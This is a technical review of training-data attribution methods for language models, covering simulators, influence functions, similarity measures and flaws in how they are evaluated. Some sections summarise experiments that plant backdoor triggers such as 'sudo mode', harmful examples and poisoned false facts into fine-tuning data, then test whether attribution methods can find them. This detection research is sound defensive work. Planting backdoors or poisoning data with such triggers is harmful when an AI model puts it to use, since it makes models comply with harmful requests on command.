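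5. It then treats this prediction as the previous loss and repeats the calculation for the next batch, until the run ends.

For example, if the projected vectors are (0.6, 0.2) for a training example and (0.3, 0.2) for the query, then Aᵢ = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. For a new run, the simulator receives only one true loss, the loss at the start.

GPTfluence can also use several previous losses, each with its own α:

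Lₜ = α₁(cₜ) Lₜ₋₁ + … + αₙ(cₜ) Lₜ₋ₙ + β(cₜ)

Chai and colleagues used only one previous loss in their main experiments. Using ten instead raised rho from 0.746 to 0.785 on RTE but barely changed it, from 0.985 to 0.983, on WebNLG, a dataset of structured facts to describe in words. They suggest that a longer history may help on understanding tasks, although the improvement on RTE is small compared with the variation between test runs.

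The encoder processes the text of the examples but has no access to the language model being tuned, so an example's Aᵢ and Bᵢ for a given query stay the same throughout training. Labels may also cause a problem. Two entailment examples that differ only in whether the answer is "yes" or "no" have nearly the same text and so probably similar embeddings. GPTfluence would tend to give them similar factors, even though training on them pushes the model in opposite directions. A wrong translation usually differs from the right one in many words, so an encoder should distinguish the two more easily.

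One of Chai and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film reviews and used each review's estimated influence on itself to decide which labels to check first. GPTfluence found mislabelled reviews at about the same rate as random checking and slightly more slowly than TracIn. Yet correcting the labels it found and retraining gave higher test accuracy than either alternative. GPTfluence's scores may have picked out reviews that matter more for training, whether or not their labels were wrong.

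### Predicting BLEU and ROUGE

In translation, the quality of the text a model writes is often more interesting than the loss. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference text, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. TracIn and influence functions need the gradient of the quantity they explain, but these scores have no usable gradient. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves the chosen words and the score unchanged, and when a word does change, the score jumps.

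Guu and colleagues point out that their simulator needs no access to gradients or parameters and could predict any quantity measured during training. Chai and colleagues had the model answer each generation query at every recorded step, scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE-L, and fitted GPTfluence to those scores instead of the loss. They left TracIn and Grad-Dot out of this comparison because neither can predict these scores.

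This is an advantage for generation tasks, although BLEU and ROUGE-L, like the loss, depend on the wording of the reference. Chai and colleagues also sampled the outputs with some randomness, which adds noise to the records the simulator learns from.

### New training examples and new queries

To check transfer in sense (c), to examples outside the simulator's records, Chai and colleagues tested GPTfluence on RTE and WebNLG with new training examples, new queries, or both. The table gives Spearman's rho between the queries' predicted and actual scores at the end of training. "Single task" means they fine-tuned the model on one dataset without instructions.

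| Tuning | Predicted score | New training examples | New queries | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | RTE loss | 0.91 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Single task | WebNLG loss | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Single task | WebNLG BLEU | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Single task | WebNLG ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Instruction tuning | RTE loss | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Instruction tuning | WebNLG loss | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
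| Instruction tuning | WebNLG BLEU | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Instruction tuning | WebNLG ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In their abstract, Chai and colleagues claim "robust generalization capabilities to unseen training data" for both fine-tuning and instruction tuning. The table supports this claim for single-task losses and, less strongly, for BLEU and ROUGE-L. It does not support the claim for instruction tuning, where the correlation with new training examples is about zero on RTE and weak on WebNLG. With familiar examples and queries, the corresponding correlations for loss were 0.64 and 0.99. The simulator performs poorly on new queries in almost every setting.

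Even where the simulator did well, it ranked the queries mostly correctly but its predictions of their losses were far off. In single-task tuning, new training examples raised the mean squared error from 0.036 to 0.346 on RTE and from 0.011 to 1.251 on WebNLG.

Part of the difficulty probably comes from using each predicted loss to predict the next, which compounds errors. Suppose the true loss stays constant, so α should be 1, but the simulator estimates it as 0.99. After the 96 steps of a single-task run, the predicted loss is 38% of the true value. After the 288 steps that the 410-million-parameter model took in instruction tuning, it is about 6%. An α of 1.01 over the same 288 steps makes the prediction almost 18 times too high. Such compounding may explain why, for new WebNLG queries after instruction tuning, the mean squared error was 22.6 with a standard deviation of about 204.

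This should affect new queries more than new training examples. When only the training examples are new, the simulator's errors vary from one example to the next and can partly cancel. A poor projection of a new query's embedding affects every factor in every batch, so the errors are more likely to be in the same direction.

Because these tests rank queries, they also don't check the effect of a single new training example. Checking that would require pairs of runs with and without the example, to compare the predicted and actual differences in a query's final loss.

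### What the records cost

Chai and colleagues carried out 352 training runs, 32 for each of five single-task datasets and 32 for each of six model sizes in instruction tuning. They used Pythia, a public family of language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They say that cost kept them from testing models of 13 billion parameters or more.

For one dataset with a pool of 200 examples, 32 runs is still far fewer than the 201 needed to leave out each example once. Once built, the simulator is also fast. Chai and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per sample for GPTfluence and 153 seconds for TracIn, but the GPTfluence figure excludes the training runs behind it. A simulator therefore saves time only when someone has many queries about the same model or already has the records. Guu and colleagues argue that developers often retrain a model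 several times anyway and track its losses as they go, except when pretraining large language models, where even one run can take months.

Measuring every query after every step takes extra time, especially when the model has to write out a full translation each time. Chai and colleagues tried measuring less often and using each measurement for the neighbouring steps too. Accuracy fell as the gaps grew. With one measurement every ten steps, they estimated that collecting the records took almost 90% less time, and GPTfluence still had errors comparable to Simfluence's and a better rho. They averaged the results over all five datasets, so the test doesn't show whether sparse records reduce accuracy more on understanding tasks or on generation tasks.

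### Imitating another method's scores

Learning from existing influence scores takes less compute than learning from training runs. *Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) describes one such method, NN-CIFT. It first uses a compute-intensive method to score a small sample of pairs, each with a training example and a target example. A network with 204,900 parameters then learns to predict these scores from the embeddings of the two texts, and predicts the scores of the remaining pairs.

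The experiments used 15,000 training examples and 5,000 target examples, which form 75 million pairs. The network learned from a 5% sample of each set, or 187,500 pairs, which is 0.25% of the total. For DELIFT, one of the methods the network imitated, the time needed to score a dataset for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from about 19 hours to under four minutes. The reported savings across all the methods range from 77% to 99%. These figures exclude computing the embeddings, on the grounds that many language-processing systems compute them anyway.

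The mean squared error was 0.067 for scores between 0 and 1, and it was no higher for pairs in which both texts were new to the network. That corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, a quarter of the scale. If the true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.083. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür compare the network with random guesses and with always answering 0, but not with always answering the average score. They also observe that most pairs have about the same influence, so always answering the average would also give a low error. The network's low error is therefore weak evidence that it can pick out the few pairs that matter.

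Their data-selection results are better evidence. They used the scores to choose 30% of the training data, fine-tuned the Llama model on it and measured how closely its answers matched the reference answers. On one instruction dataset, the ROUGE score was 51.2 with LESS, 51.6 with NN-CIFT's imitation of LESS, and 41.7 with a random 30%. These are single runs, but the imitation clearly kept much of what made LESS useful for selecting data. However, choosing almost a third of a dataset is easier than finding the ten examples most responsible for one answer.

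NN-CIFT reproduces any errors in the scores it is trained to predict. None of those scores comes from leave-one-out retraining, although Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür call them the ground truth. LESS compares the directions of gradients and ignores their size. DELIFT measures how much a training example helps when it appears in the prompt, which involves no training. If LESS ranks the wrong examples highest for translation queries, a network that matches its scores exactly will rank them highest too, and its measured error will be zero. NN-CIFT's network also takes only text embeddings as input, so, like GPTfluence, it may have difficulty distinguishing two examples that differ only in their label.

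The new pairs in these tests came from the same dataset as the sample. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür leave larger shifts in the data to future work and suggest retraining the network in the meantime, which takes little compute. For a mixture of tasks, the 5% sample should include both entailment and translation examples, because their results don't show that a network trained on scores for one would work on the other.

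## Estimates from similarity of internal states and text

The attribution methods that need the least compute represent the query and each training example as vectors or lists of words, and score the example by how similar the two are. They don't estimate the effect of training on the example. By contrast, EK-FAC does estimate this effect, and in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026), it took about an hour on 16 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for one query, using a model with only 1 billion parameters.

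### Hidden states and embeddings

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token in a text. Representation similarity compares the hidden states of the training example and the query. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) traces this idea to work from 1999. For text classifiers, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) measured similarity by Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine.

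The usual version, RepSim, takes the last token's state in the final layer. A token's state depends on that token and all the earlier ones, so the last state can summarise the whole text. Mean pooling instead averages the final-layer states of all the tokens.

The choice between averaging the token states and using only the last one matters for labels. Take an entailment example with a 40-token question and the one-token answer "yes". Changing the answer to "no" leaves the first 40 states unchanged, so the average moves by only 1/41 of the difference between the two label states. The last-token state is the label's own state and can change much more. In a translation example, perhaps half the tokens belong to the answer, but the last one is usually a full stop.

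Vectors can also come from a separate embedding model. Schoenegger and Roth use two such models, each with 8 billion parameters. The scores depend only on the texts, so they would be the same for a model that had learned nothing from the training example. AirRep, the method in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), addresses this by training its encoder to do attribution for a particular task and model. It also combines the vectors of several examples to estimate their influence as a group.

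### Word overlap and BM25

BM25 is a ranking formula from search engines. OLMoTrace, a tool that traces the outputs of the OLMo-2 language model to its training data, uses it to rank the documents it finds. For each word in the query, BM25 multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

- how often the word occurs in the query
- how rare the word is: ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where n of the N training texts contain it
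- how often it occurs in the training text, with diminishing returns: c / (c + k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length)), where c is the count

Suppose the query is "The bridge closed", there are 1,000 training texts, and one of average length contains "the" four times and "bridge" once. With the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, its score is 2.15:

| Query word | Texts containing it | Rarity | Count in this text | Contribution |
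|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.08 |
| bridge | 10 | 4.56 | 1 | 2.07 |
| closed | 50 | 2.99 | 0 | 0 |

A second occurrence of "bridge" would raise that word's contribution only to 2.85, and doubling the length of the text would lower it to 1.47. A text about a viaduct that has shut scores zero for both words.

Instruction templates affect these scores too. If 30 of the 1,000 texts are entailment questions containing the word "conclude", the word's rarity is 3.49, so a match on it counts about three quarters as much as a match on "bridge". A template with several such words could easily outweigh the topic, and BM25 would then mostly return other examples of the same task.

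### When a similar example has no influence

All these methods assume that a training example close to the query must have influenced the model's output. The output layer shows how this relates to gradients. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix to score every possible next token. For a single token, the gradient for that matrix is the product of h and an error vector e, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The dot product of two such gradients is

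g_q · g_z = (h_q · h_z) × (e_q · e_z)

Representation similarity keeps the first factor and drops the second. Suppose the query's correct answer is "yes", the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and three training examples have equally similar hidden states:

| Training example | h_q · h_z | e_q · e_z | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes", probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
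| Answer "yes", probability 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Answer "no", probability 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

The model has already learned the example in the second row, so another training step on it changes very little. If the model already knew the answer before fine-tuning, a near-duplicate of the query could rank first by similarity and still have almost no leave-one-out effect. It might have a larger effect if the other training data would otherwise make the model forget the answer. The example in the third row is harmful, but its similarity score is as high as the others.

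Similarity can also fail because the match is superficial. In experiments by Anders and colleagues, BM25 ranked an irrelevant document about Scrum, a project-management method, third for a query about opening locked doors. EK-FAC ranked the same document 9,772nd. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses similarity to retrieve training data but explicitly makes no claim about training influence.

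### Influence functions against representation similarity

Despite these weaknesses, representation similarity clearly beat influence functions in the best-known comparison of the two on large language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; published in Findings of EMNLP 2025). Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, then compared RepSim with DataInf, LiSSA (the iterative approximation that Koh and Liang used), and a "Hessian-free" score, which is the plain dot product of gradients.

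There were three kinds of task:

- **Harmful data.** The training set mixed 20 harmful requests and responses with harmless instructions. Given a harmful response from the fine-tuned model, the methods had to find the harmful training examples.
- **Classes.** Each query belonged to a class, and the methods had to find training examples of the same class. Emotion has five emotions to recognise, Grammars has ten ways of rewriting a sentence, and MathQA has ten types of arithmetic problem.
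- **Backdoors.** Some training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode". The methods had to find examples with the same trigger as the query.

Accuracy is the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example was of the right kind. Coverage, in brackets, is the percentage of the top c examples that were, where c is the number of such examples in the training set. These are the results for Llama2-7b:

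| Task | Hessian-free | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 95.0 (65.4) | 95.0 (65.5) | 92.5 (58.8) | 97.5 (97.9) |
| 20 harmful, 230 harmless | 0.1 (13.4) | 0.3 (14.3) | 7.3 (13.6) | 97.7 (51.3) |
| Emotion | 26.7 (23.3) | 27.2 (23.4) | 33.2 (27.5) | 88.5 (48.0) |
| Grammars | 14.0 (12.6) | 15.0 (12.9) | 39.0 (24.4) | 100 (98.3) |
| MathQA | 98.0 (85.1) | 98.0 (85.1) | 99.0 (85.2) | 100 (100) |
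| One trigger | 72.0 (73.0) | 72.0 (73.1) | 73.0 (76.0) | 100 (99.9) |
| Five triggers | 42.6 (24.8) | 42.6 (24.9) | 26.0 (26.9) | 100 (91.3) |

Choosing at random would score about 20% on Emotion, 10% on Grammars and 8% with 230 harmless examples. Two of the gradient-based scores are far below 8%, which suggests a systematic bias. This could happen if a few harmless examples with very large gradients rank at the top for nearly every query.

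RepSim's coverage is lower than its accuracy. On Mistral with 230 harmless examples, its top choice was harmful 96% of the time, but it found only about three of the 20 harmful examples (16.1% coverage). The best gradient-based method found about two.

The results don't consistently follow the distinction between understanding and generation. Li and colleagues describe all three class datasets as text generation, but Emotion's outputs are labels, so this report counts it as an understanding task. The gradient-based methods did poorly on Emotion and Grammars but well on MathQA, where the answers include the reasoning. RepSim's coverage was lowest on Emotion, perhaps because sentences expressing the same emotion can be about any subject, while problems of one MathQA type share most of their wording.

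### Three proposed causes

The first cause Li and colleagues propose is approximation error. They argue that the Hessian of a large model has low rank, so the loss curves in only a few directions. Even a small damping term λ then reduces the influence function to roughly the plain gradient product. The nearly identical results for LiSSA and the Hessian-free score fit this explanation.

The proof has a gap because it uses a series that converges only if the curvature is smaller than λ, which low rank doesn't guarantee. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse is 10 in a flat direction but about 0.9 in a direction with a curvature of 1. Training gradients may well point along the few curved directions, where this difference matters. The argument also doesn't explain why the gradient product itself fails, only why the methods resemble it.

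The second cause is uncertain convergence. Li and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and measured accuracy at each one. RepSim did well throughout. DataInf and the Hessian-free score did poorly and were unstable, and their accuracy rose and fell together.

The third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in the parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmless data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on harmful data did (a distance of 0.13), but the harmless data raised the share of harmful requests it complied with by 0.24 percentage points, while the harmful data raised it by 90.71 points.

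This shows that the length of a parameter change predicts behaviour poorly, but influence functions also use the change's direction, so two changes of equal length can have opposite scores. Li and colleagues did not test whether the predicted changes in loss were also the same for both kinds of data. If they were, the comparison would be evidence against influence functions.

### Do the tasks favour similarity?

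A method does well on these tasks by finding examples of the same category, which is close to what representation similarity is designed to do. Li and colleagues define influential examples as those with the same class, the same trigger, or harmful content, and they don't measure leave-one-out effects. Grammars has 90 training examples for each way of rewriting a sentence. Removing one of them probably changes little, so a method that correctly gave all 90 a low score would fail the test. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained small models on controlled data, the influential examples did not always have the property in question.

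Other tests rely on similar assumptions. *Select or Project?* (2026) paraphrases training examples and requires a method to rank each original above closely related alternatives. This requirement is reasonable when the model still has something to learn from the original, but it can fail when the model has already learned that example.

The harmful-data task has better support. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data and 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. For a response explaining insider trading, DataInf ranked an answer about recycling paper highest, but that answer can't plausibly have taught the model to comply. However, both answers are numbered lists, and an example that teaches the list format may lower the loss on the response without making it harmful.

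Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected. On Emotion and Grammars, RepSim's selections gave better results than the others, while on MathQA all the selections did about as well as the full data. This is evidence that RepSim selected more useful training sets. But if a gradient-based method selects the same few examples for many queries, the combined training set will be small and repetitive, and the model may do worse for that reason alone.

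In a direct reply, *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) point out that Li and colleagues used default implementations that average influence scores over all the model's layers, so a large score from one layer can dominate, or scores from different layers can cancel. Vitel and Chhabra instead computed scores for separate groups of layers. They also tried voting, in which the training example ranked least influential for each layer and query gets the most votes.

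Vitel and Chhabra tested this by adding noise to eight understanding datasets, removing the 30% of examples with the lowest influence and retraining. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10–15% higher than the worst, and voting usually improved DataInf and TracIn further. But on Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers with averaged scores did better than removing examples at random. Better settings can help, but Vitel and Chhabra did not rerun the original tasks or include RepSim, so their results do not overturn RepSim's lead on those tasks.

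### Tracing through gradients of representations

The group behind the failure study later combined hidden states with gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe a method called RepT (representation gradient tracing), which scores training examples in four steps:

1. Choose one layer, normally the one whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before. If no layer stands out, use the last.
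2. Take the hidden state of the prompt's final token, which summarises the request.
3. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. This indicates how the state would have to change to make the target response more likely.
4. Join the two vectors, and score each training example by the cosine between its joined vector and the query's.

If scores depended only on the similarity of prompt states, two examples with the same question and opposite answers would score the same. RepT can separate them because their gradients differ. Near-duplicates that the model has already learned remain a problem. Their gradients are close to zero, so their scores depend almost entirely on the hidden states, and they can still rank near the top.

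Li and colleagues tested RepT on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones, or added a trigger to 5% of 5,000 examples to make the model insert insults. In two further tests, 100 of 1,000 examples taught a false fact, replacing silver (Ag) with sodium (Na) or Canada with Korea. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for Llama-2-7B, which is 1 when all the planted examples rank first:

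| Planted data | Influence function | TracIn | LESS | LoGra | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.086 | 0.117 | 0.591 | 0.191 | 1.000 |
| Trigger | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 1.000 |
| Silver → sodium | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.588 | 0.988 |
| Canada → Korea | 0.414 | 0.542 | 0.391 | 0.409 | 0.962 |

LoGra, another gradient-based method, compresses gradients. RepT's lowest result on any of the three models was 0.932. For Llama-2-7B, RepT stores 14 kilobytes per example, compared with 8 megabytes for a full LoRA gradient. When all parameters were tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours.

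Part of the difference comes from answer length. Li and colleagues found that shorter responses had larger parameter gradients, as expected when the loss averages over tokens, while the norms of RepT's vectors stayed stable. On Llama-2-7B, normalising the gradients raised TracIn's precision among its top 100 harmful-data results from 0.113 to 0.281, still far below RepT's 0.996.

The main comparison leaves out plain representation similarity, which performed best in the group's earlier study. A separate test on harmful data shows that combining the state and the gradient works better than using either alone, but the benefit on the other tasks is unclear. The planted examples again serve as the correct answers, so the near-perfect scores measure how well RepT finds a known group and don't establish the effect of any single example.

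RepT uses the first response token, which may also suit these tasks better than translation. The opening of a response often determines whether the model complies with a harmful request or refuses it, and a one-word label has few or no tokens after the first. A translation, however, can begin correctly and go wrong at the twentieth word. RepT can score individual tokens within a training example, but averaging over all tokens to rank whole examples made its results worse.

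## Predicting losses on understanding and generation tasks after instruction tuning

Claim (a) was that a method accurate on one type of task is also accurate on the other. *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai et al., 2024) tests this most directly, comparing GPTfluence with Simfluence, TracIn and Grad-Dot on both types of task in the same instruction-tuned models. The models are small and old, but no later study seems to have repeated the comparison.

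The gradient-based methods predicted losses almost perfectly on translation and hardly at all on some understanding tasks. They therefore seem to fall far short of claim (a), but much of this difference could come from how the test scores a method.

### The comparison

Chai and colleagues tuned Pythia models on examples from six FLAN datasets. For each run, they sampled 128 examples from each dataset's pool of 200, or 768 in total. They trained the 410-million-parameter model for three epochs (288 steps) and the two larger models for two (192 steps). The queries came from five of the datasets. RTE, SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) are understanding tasks, while WebNLG and WMT-16 German–English are generation tasks. The sixth dataset, which consists of news articles to summarise, was used only for training.

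The simulators were trained on 27 runs and tested on five held-out runs. GPTfluence used one simulator for all five tasks. The table gives Spearman's rho between the queries' predicted and actual final losses. The averages for each type of task are calculated here from the published results.

| Method | Model | RTE | SST-2 | BoolQ | Understanding average | WebNLG | WMT-16 | Generation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
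| TracIn | 410M | 0.460 | −0.089 | −0.066 | 0.102 | 0.836 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| TracIn | 1B | −0.203 | −0.058 | 0.649 | 0.129 | 0.885 | 0.981 | 0.933 |
| TracIn | 2.8B | 0.573 | 0.801 | 0.184 | 0.519 | 0.978 | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| Simfluence | 410M | 0.426 | 0.696 | 0.793 | 0.638 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Simfluence | 1B | 0.360 | 0.712 | 0.862 | 0.645 | 0.823 | 0.925 | 0.874 |
| Simfluence | 2.8B | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.681 | 0.813 | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
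| GPTfluence | 410M | 0.644 | 0.834 | 0.828 | 0.769 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| GPTfluence | 1B | 0.757 | 0.807 | 0.953 | 0.839 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| GPTfluence | 2.8B | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Every method has a higher average on generation than on understanding at every model size. For GPTfluence, the gap shrinks from 0.23 at 410M to 0.03 at 2.8B. TracIn's results on individual understanding tasks vary across model sizes with no clear trend. On BoolQ, for example, its rho goes from −0.07 to 0.65 and then to 0.18, while on generation it never falls below 0.83.

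Which method ranks the queries better also depends on the type of task. Simfluence beats TracIn in eight of the nine understanding comparisons, but TracIn beats Simfluence in four of the six generation comparisons.

The 2.8B results are hard to compare with the others because Chai and colleagues tuned that model with LoRA and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, fifty times the rate for the 410M and 1B models. Any of these differences could explain TracIn's higher average on understanding.

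It could also be partly an error. Grad-Dot's rho is within 0.005 of TracIn's in every other case, but on SST-2 at 2.8B it is −0.801 and TracIn's is +0.801, which suggests that one of the signs is wrong. If TracIn's is the wrong one, the understanding average at 2.8B drops from 0.52 to about −0.01.

The differences between the simulators are also uncertain. On RTE at 410M, GPTfluence's rho is 0.22 higher than Simfluence's, but Simfluence's rho has a standard deviation of 0.34 across runs. With only five runs, the gap could easily be due to chance.

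### What "no change" would score

A method could ignore the training data and predict that each query's loss will stay at its starting value. This prediction contains no information about influence, so a good test should give it a low score. In the test that Guu and colleagues designed and Chai and colleagues adopted, this prediction is always available because every simulator receives the query's true starting loss.

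Here are five invented understanding queries and five invented generation queries. The understanding losses fall a lot as the model learns to answer in the right form, but the generation losses barely change.

| Understanding query | Loss at start | Loss at end | Generation query | Loss at start | Loss at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 2.4 | 0.7 | G1 | 3.0 | 2.90 |
| U2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | G2 | 2.5 | 2.40 |
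| U3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | G3 | 2.0 | 1.85 |
| U4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | G4 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| U5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | G5 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The understanding queries start with ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and end with ranks 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3. The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 18 / 120 = 0.1. For the generation queries, only G3 and G4 change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 0.9. With these invented numbers, "no change" has the same averages as TracIn had at 410M.

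A method can score a high rho on the generation queries even if it gets the direction of every change wrong. With the sign of each change reversed, the method would predict 3.10, 2.60, 2.15, 1.90 and 1.25. These predictions are in the same order as the starting losses, and rho is still 0.9. A high rho on generation may therefore mean only that the same queries are hard before and after tuning, as when a translation query has a rare name or an unusually worded reference.

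On understanding tasks, tuning can change the order by making one answer more probable on every query, whatever the individual queries contain. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 on every entailment query before tuning and 0.6 afterwards. The loss on queries whose correct answer is "yes" falls from 1.20 to 0.51, while the loss on the "no" queries rises from 0.36 to 0.92. Every "yes" query goes from being harder than the "no" queries to being easier, so "no change" gets a strongly negative rho. If the direction of this shift depends on which answer is more probable under the untuned model, rho could also swing between model sizes as TracIn's did. This explanation is a guess, but it is easy to check against the losses for each label.

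### Whether TracIn predicted anything more

The appendix to *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* describes how TracIn and Grad-Dot calculate their scores, but not how those scores are converted into predicted losses. The paper also doesn't report a no-change baseline. It is therefore unclear how much TracIn improves on predicting from the starting loss alone, though there are some clues.

Guu and colleagues made the same conversion by starting from the query's initial loss and subtracting TracIn's predicted reduction at each step. Because TracIn's formula assumes plain SGD, its predicted curves often had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale. They therefore multiplied its predictions by the factor that best fitted the true losses, an advantage the other methods did not get.

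They add that the wrong scale does not affect rho, because rho depends only on order. That is true if every predicted loss is off by the same factor, but it may not be if the starting losses are right and only the changes are off. Suppose two queries start at 2.0 and 1.5 and end at 0.5 and 1.0. A method that predicts both changes in the right proportion, but at a hundredth of their true size, puts the final losses at 1.985 and 1.495, which are almost unchanged and in the wrong order.

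The learning rates make this plausible here. At 410M the rate started at 2 × 10⁻⁷ and fell steadily to zero, averaging about 10⁻⁷ over 288 steps. For TracIn to predict a total drop of 0.1, the dot product of the query's gradient and the batch's average gradient would have to be about 3,500. If the two gradients had equal lengths and pointed in the same direction, each would need a length of about 59. That would be unusually large, especially for long answers, since training programs often cap gradients at a length of 1. But AdamW can move a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step even if its gradient is tiny. Unless Chai and colleagues rescaled the scores, TracIn probably predicted almost no change on translation.

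The generation results fit this. On WebNLG at 410M, TracIn with ten checkpoints, TracIn with every step and Grad-Dot have nearly the same mean squared error (0.048, 0.050 and 0.062), as they would if all three were adding very little to the same starting losses. On WMT-16 at 2.8B, TracIn's error is 0.001, equal to GPTfluence's. At 1B, Simfluence, a simulator fitted to 27 runs, has an error of 0.171 on WMT-16, about fourteen times TracIn's 0.012, even though TracIn may have done little more than copy the first loss.

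The RTE results are harder to explain. At 410M, the error is 0.757 for TracIn with every step and 12.061 for Grad-Dot, so at least one of them predicted large changes. Yet their rhos are nearly equal, at 0.460 and 0.459. The two methods may have given nearly proportional scores, or the scores may have entered the ranking in some other way.

TracIn's rho on SST-2 could not have been −0.09 if it had predicted the changes correctly. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that TracIn fails to predict final losses on some understanding tasks than that it succeeds on generation. The failure could come from the scale alone, though, and TracIn might then still rank the training examples for a single query reasonably well.

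### What the simulators may have learned

GPTfluence clearly does more than copy the starting loss, because otherwise its results on understanding tasks would probably look like TracIn's. But it could do well by learning each query's usual final loss, because the held-out runs used the same queries as the 27 earlier runs and much of the same training data. Each run draws 128 of the 200 examples in a pool, so a new run shares an average of 82 examples with any earlier run.

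Suppose one query's final loss was always between 0.45 and 0.55 in the earlier runs, and another's was always between 0.95 and 1.05. Predicting roughly their averages, 0.5 and 1.0, will put them in the right order in the next run, whichever training examples it contains. Such averages would also account for a shift towards "yes" that happens in every run, without estimating the effect of any training example. A fair test would include them as a baseline alongside "no change", and Chai and colleagues report neither.

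GPTfluence's tests on new data give mixed evidence. On new queries after instruction tuning, its rho fell to about zero on RTE and to 0.25 on WebNLG, so most of its success depends on having records for the query. If the new WebNLG queries behave like the familiar ones, using each query's first loss as the prediction would probably have scored far above 0.25, since TracIn reached 0.84 on that task.

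In instruction tuning, new training examples reduced rho on RTE from 0.64 to −0.08 even though the queries were familiar, which is evidence against GPTfluence having simply memorised each query's final loss. In single-task tuning, however, rho on RTE was higher with new training examples (0.91) than with familiar ones (0.75), which would be odd if rho measured knowledge of the examples.

### Squared errors need a scale

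Mean squared error seems to avoid the problem with rankings because it measures how close the predicted losses are to the actual ones. Losses on generation tasks also look much easier to predict by this measure. For the 410M-parameter model, GPTfluence's error is 0.220 on RTE, 0.111 on SST-2 and 0.132 on BoolQ, but 0.002 on both WebNLG and WMT-16.

The invented queries show why these numbers can't be compared directly. "No change" has an average squared error of 1.85 on the five understanding queries and 0.009 on the five generation queries. A method with an error of 0.1 on understanding and 0.008 on generation would remove about 95% of the no-change error on understanding but only 11% on generation, even though its generation error is over twelve times smaller. Dividing each error by the no-change error for the same task would put the tasks on a common scale.

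Averaging the raw errors over tasks almost completely hides those on generation. Chai and colleagues report an average error of 0.093 for GPTfluence at 410M. The two generation tasks contribute less than 1% of the summed error, so doubling their errors would hardly change the average.

### Predicting BLEU and ROUGE-L

For the two generation tasks, Chai and colleagues also compared how well the two simulators predict BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. The table gives rho between the queries' predicted and actual scores after instruction tuning:

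| Score | Simfluence 410M | Simfluence 1B | Simfluence 2.8B | GPTfluence 410M | GPTfluence 1B | GPTfluence 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG BLEU | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| WebNLG ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| WMT-16 BLEU | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| WMT-16 ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

GPTfluence does better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. All the values are lower than GPTfluence's values for loss, as one would expect of scores that change in jumps and include sampling noise.

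Predicting no change is a strong baseline here as well. If a model produces the same translation before and after tuning, its BLEU score stays the same, so the initial score predicts the final one perfectly. At a learning rate as low as 2 × 10⁻⁷, this may have happened for many queries.

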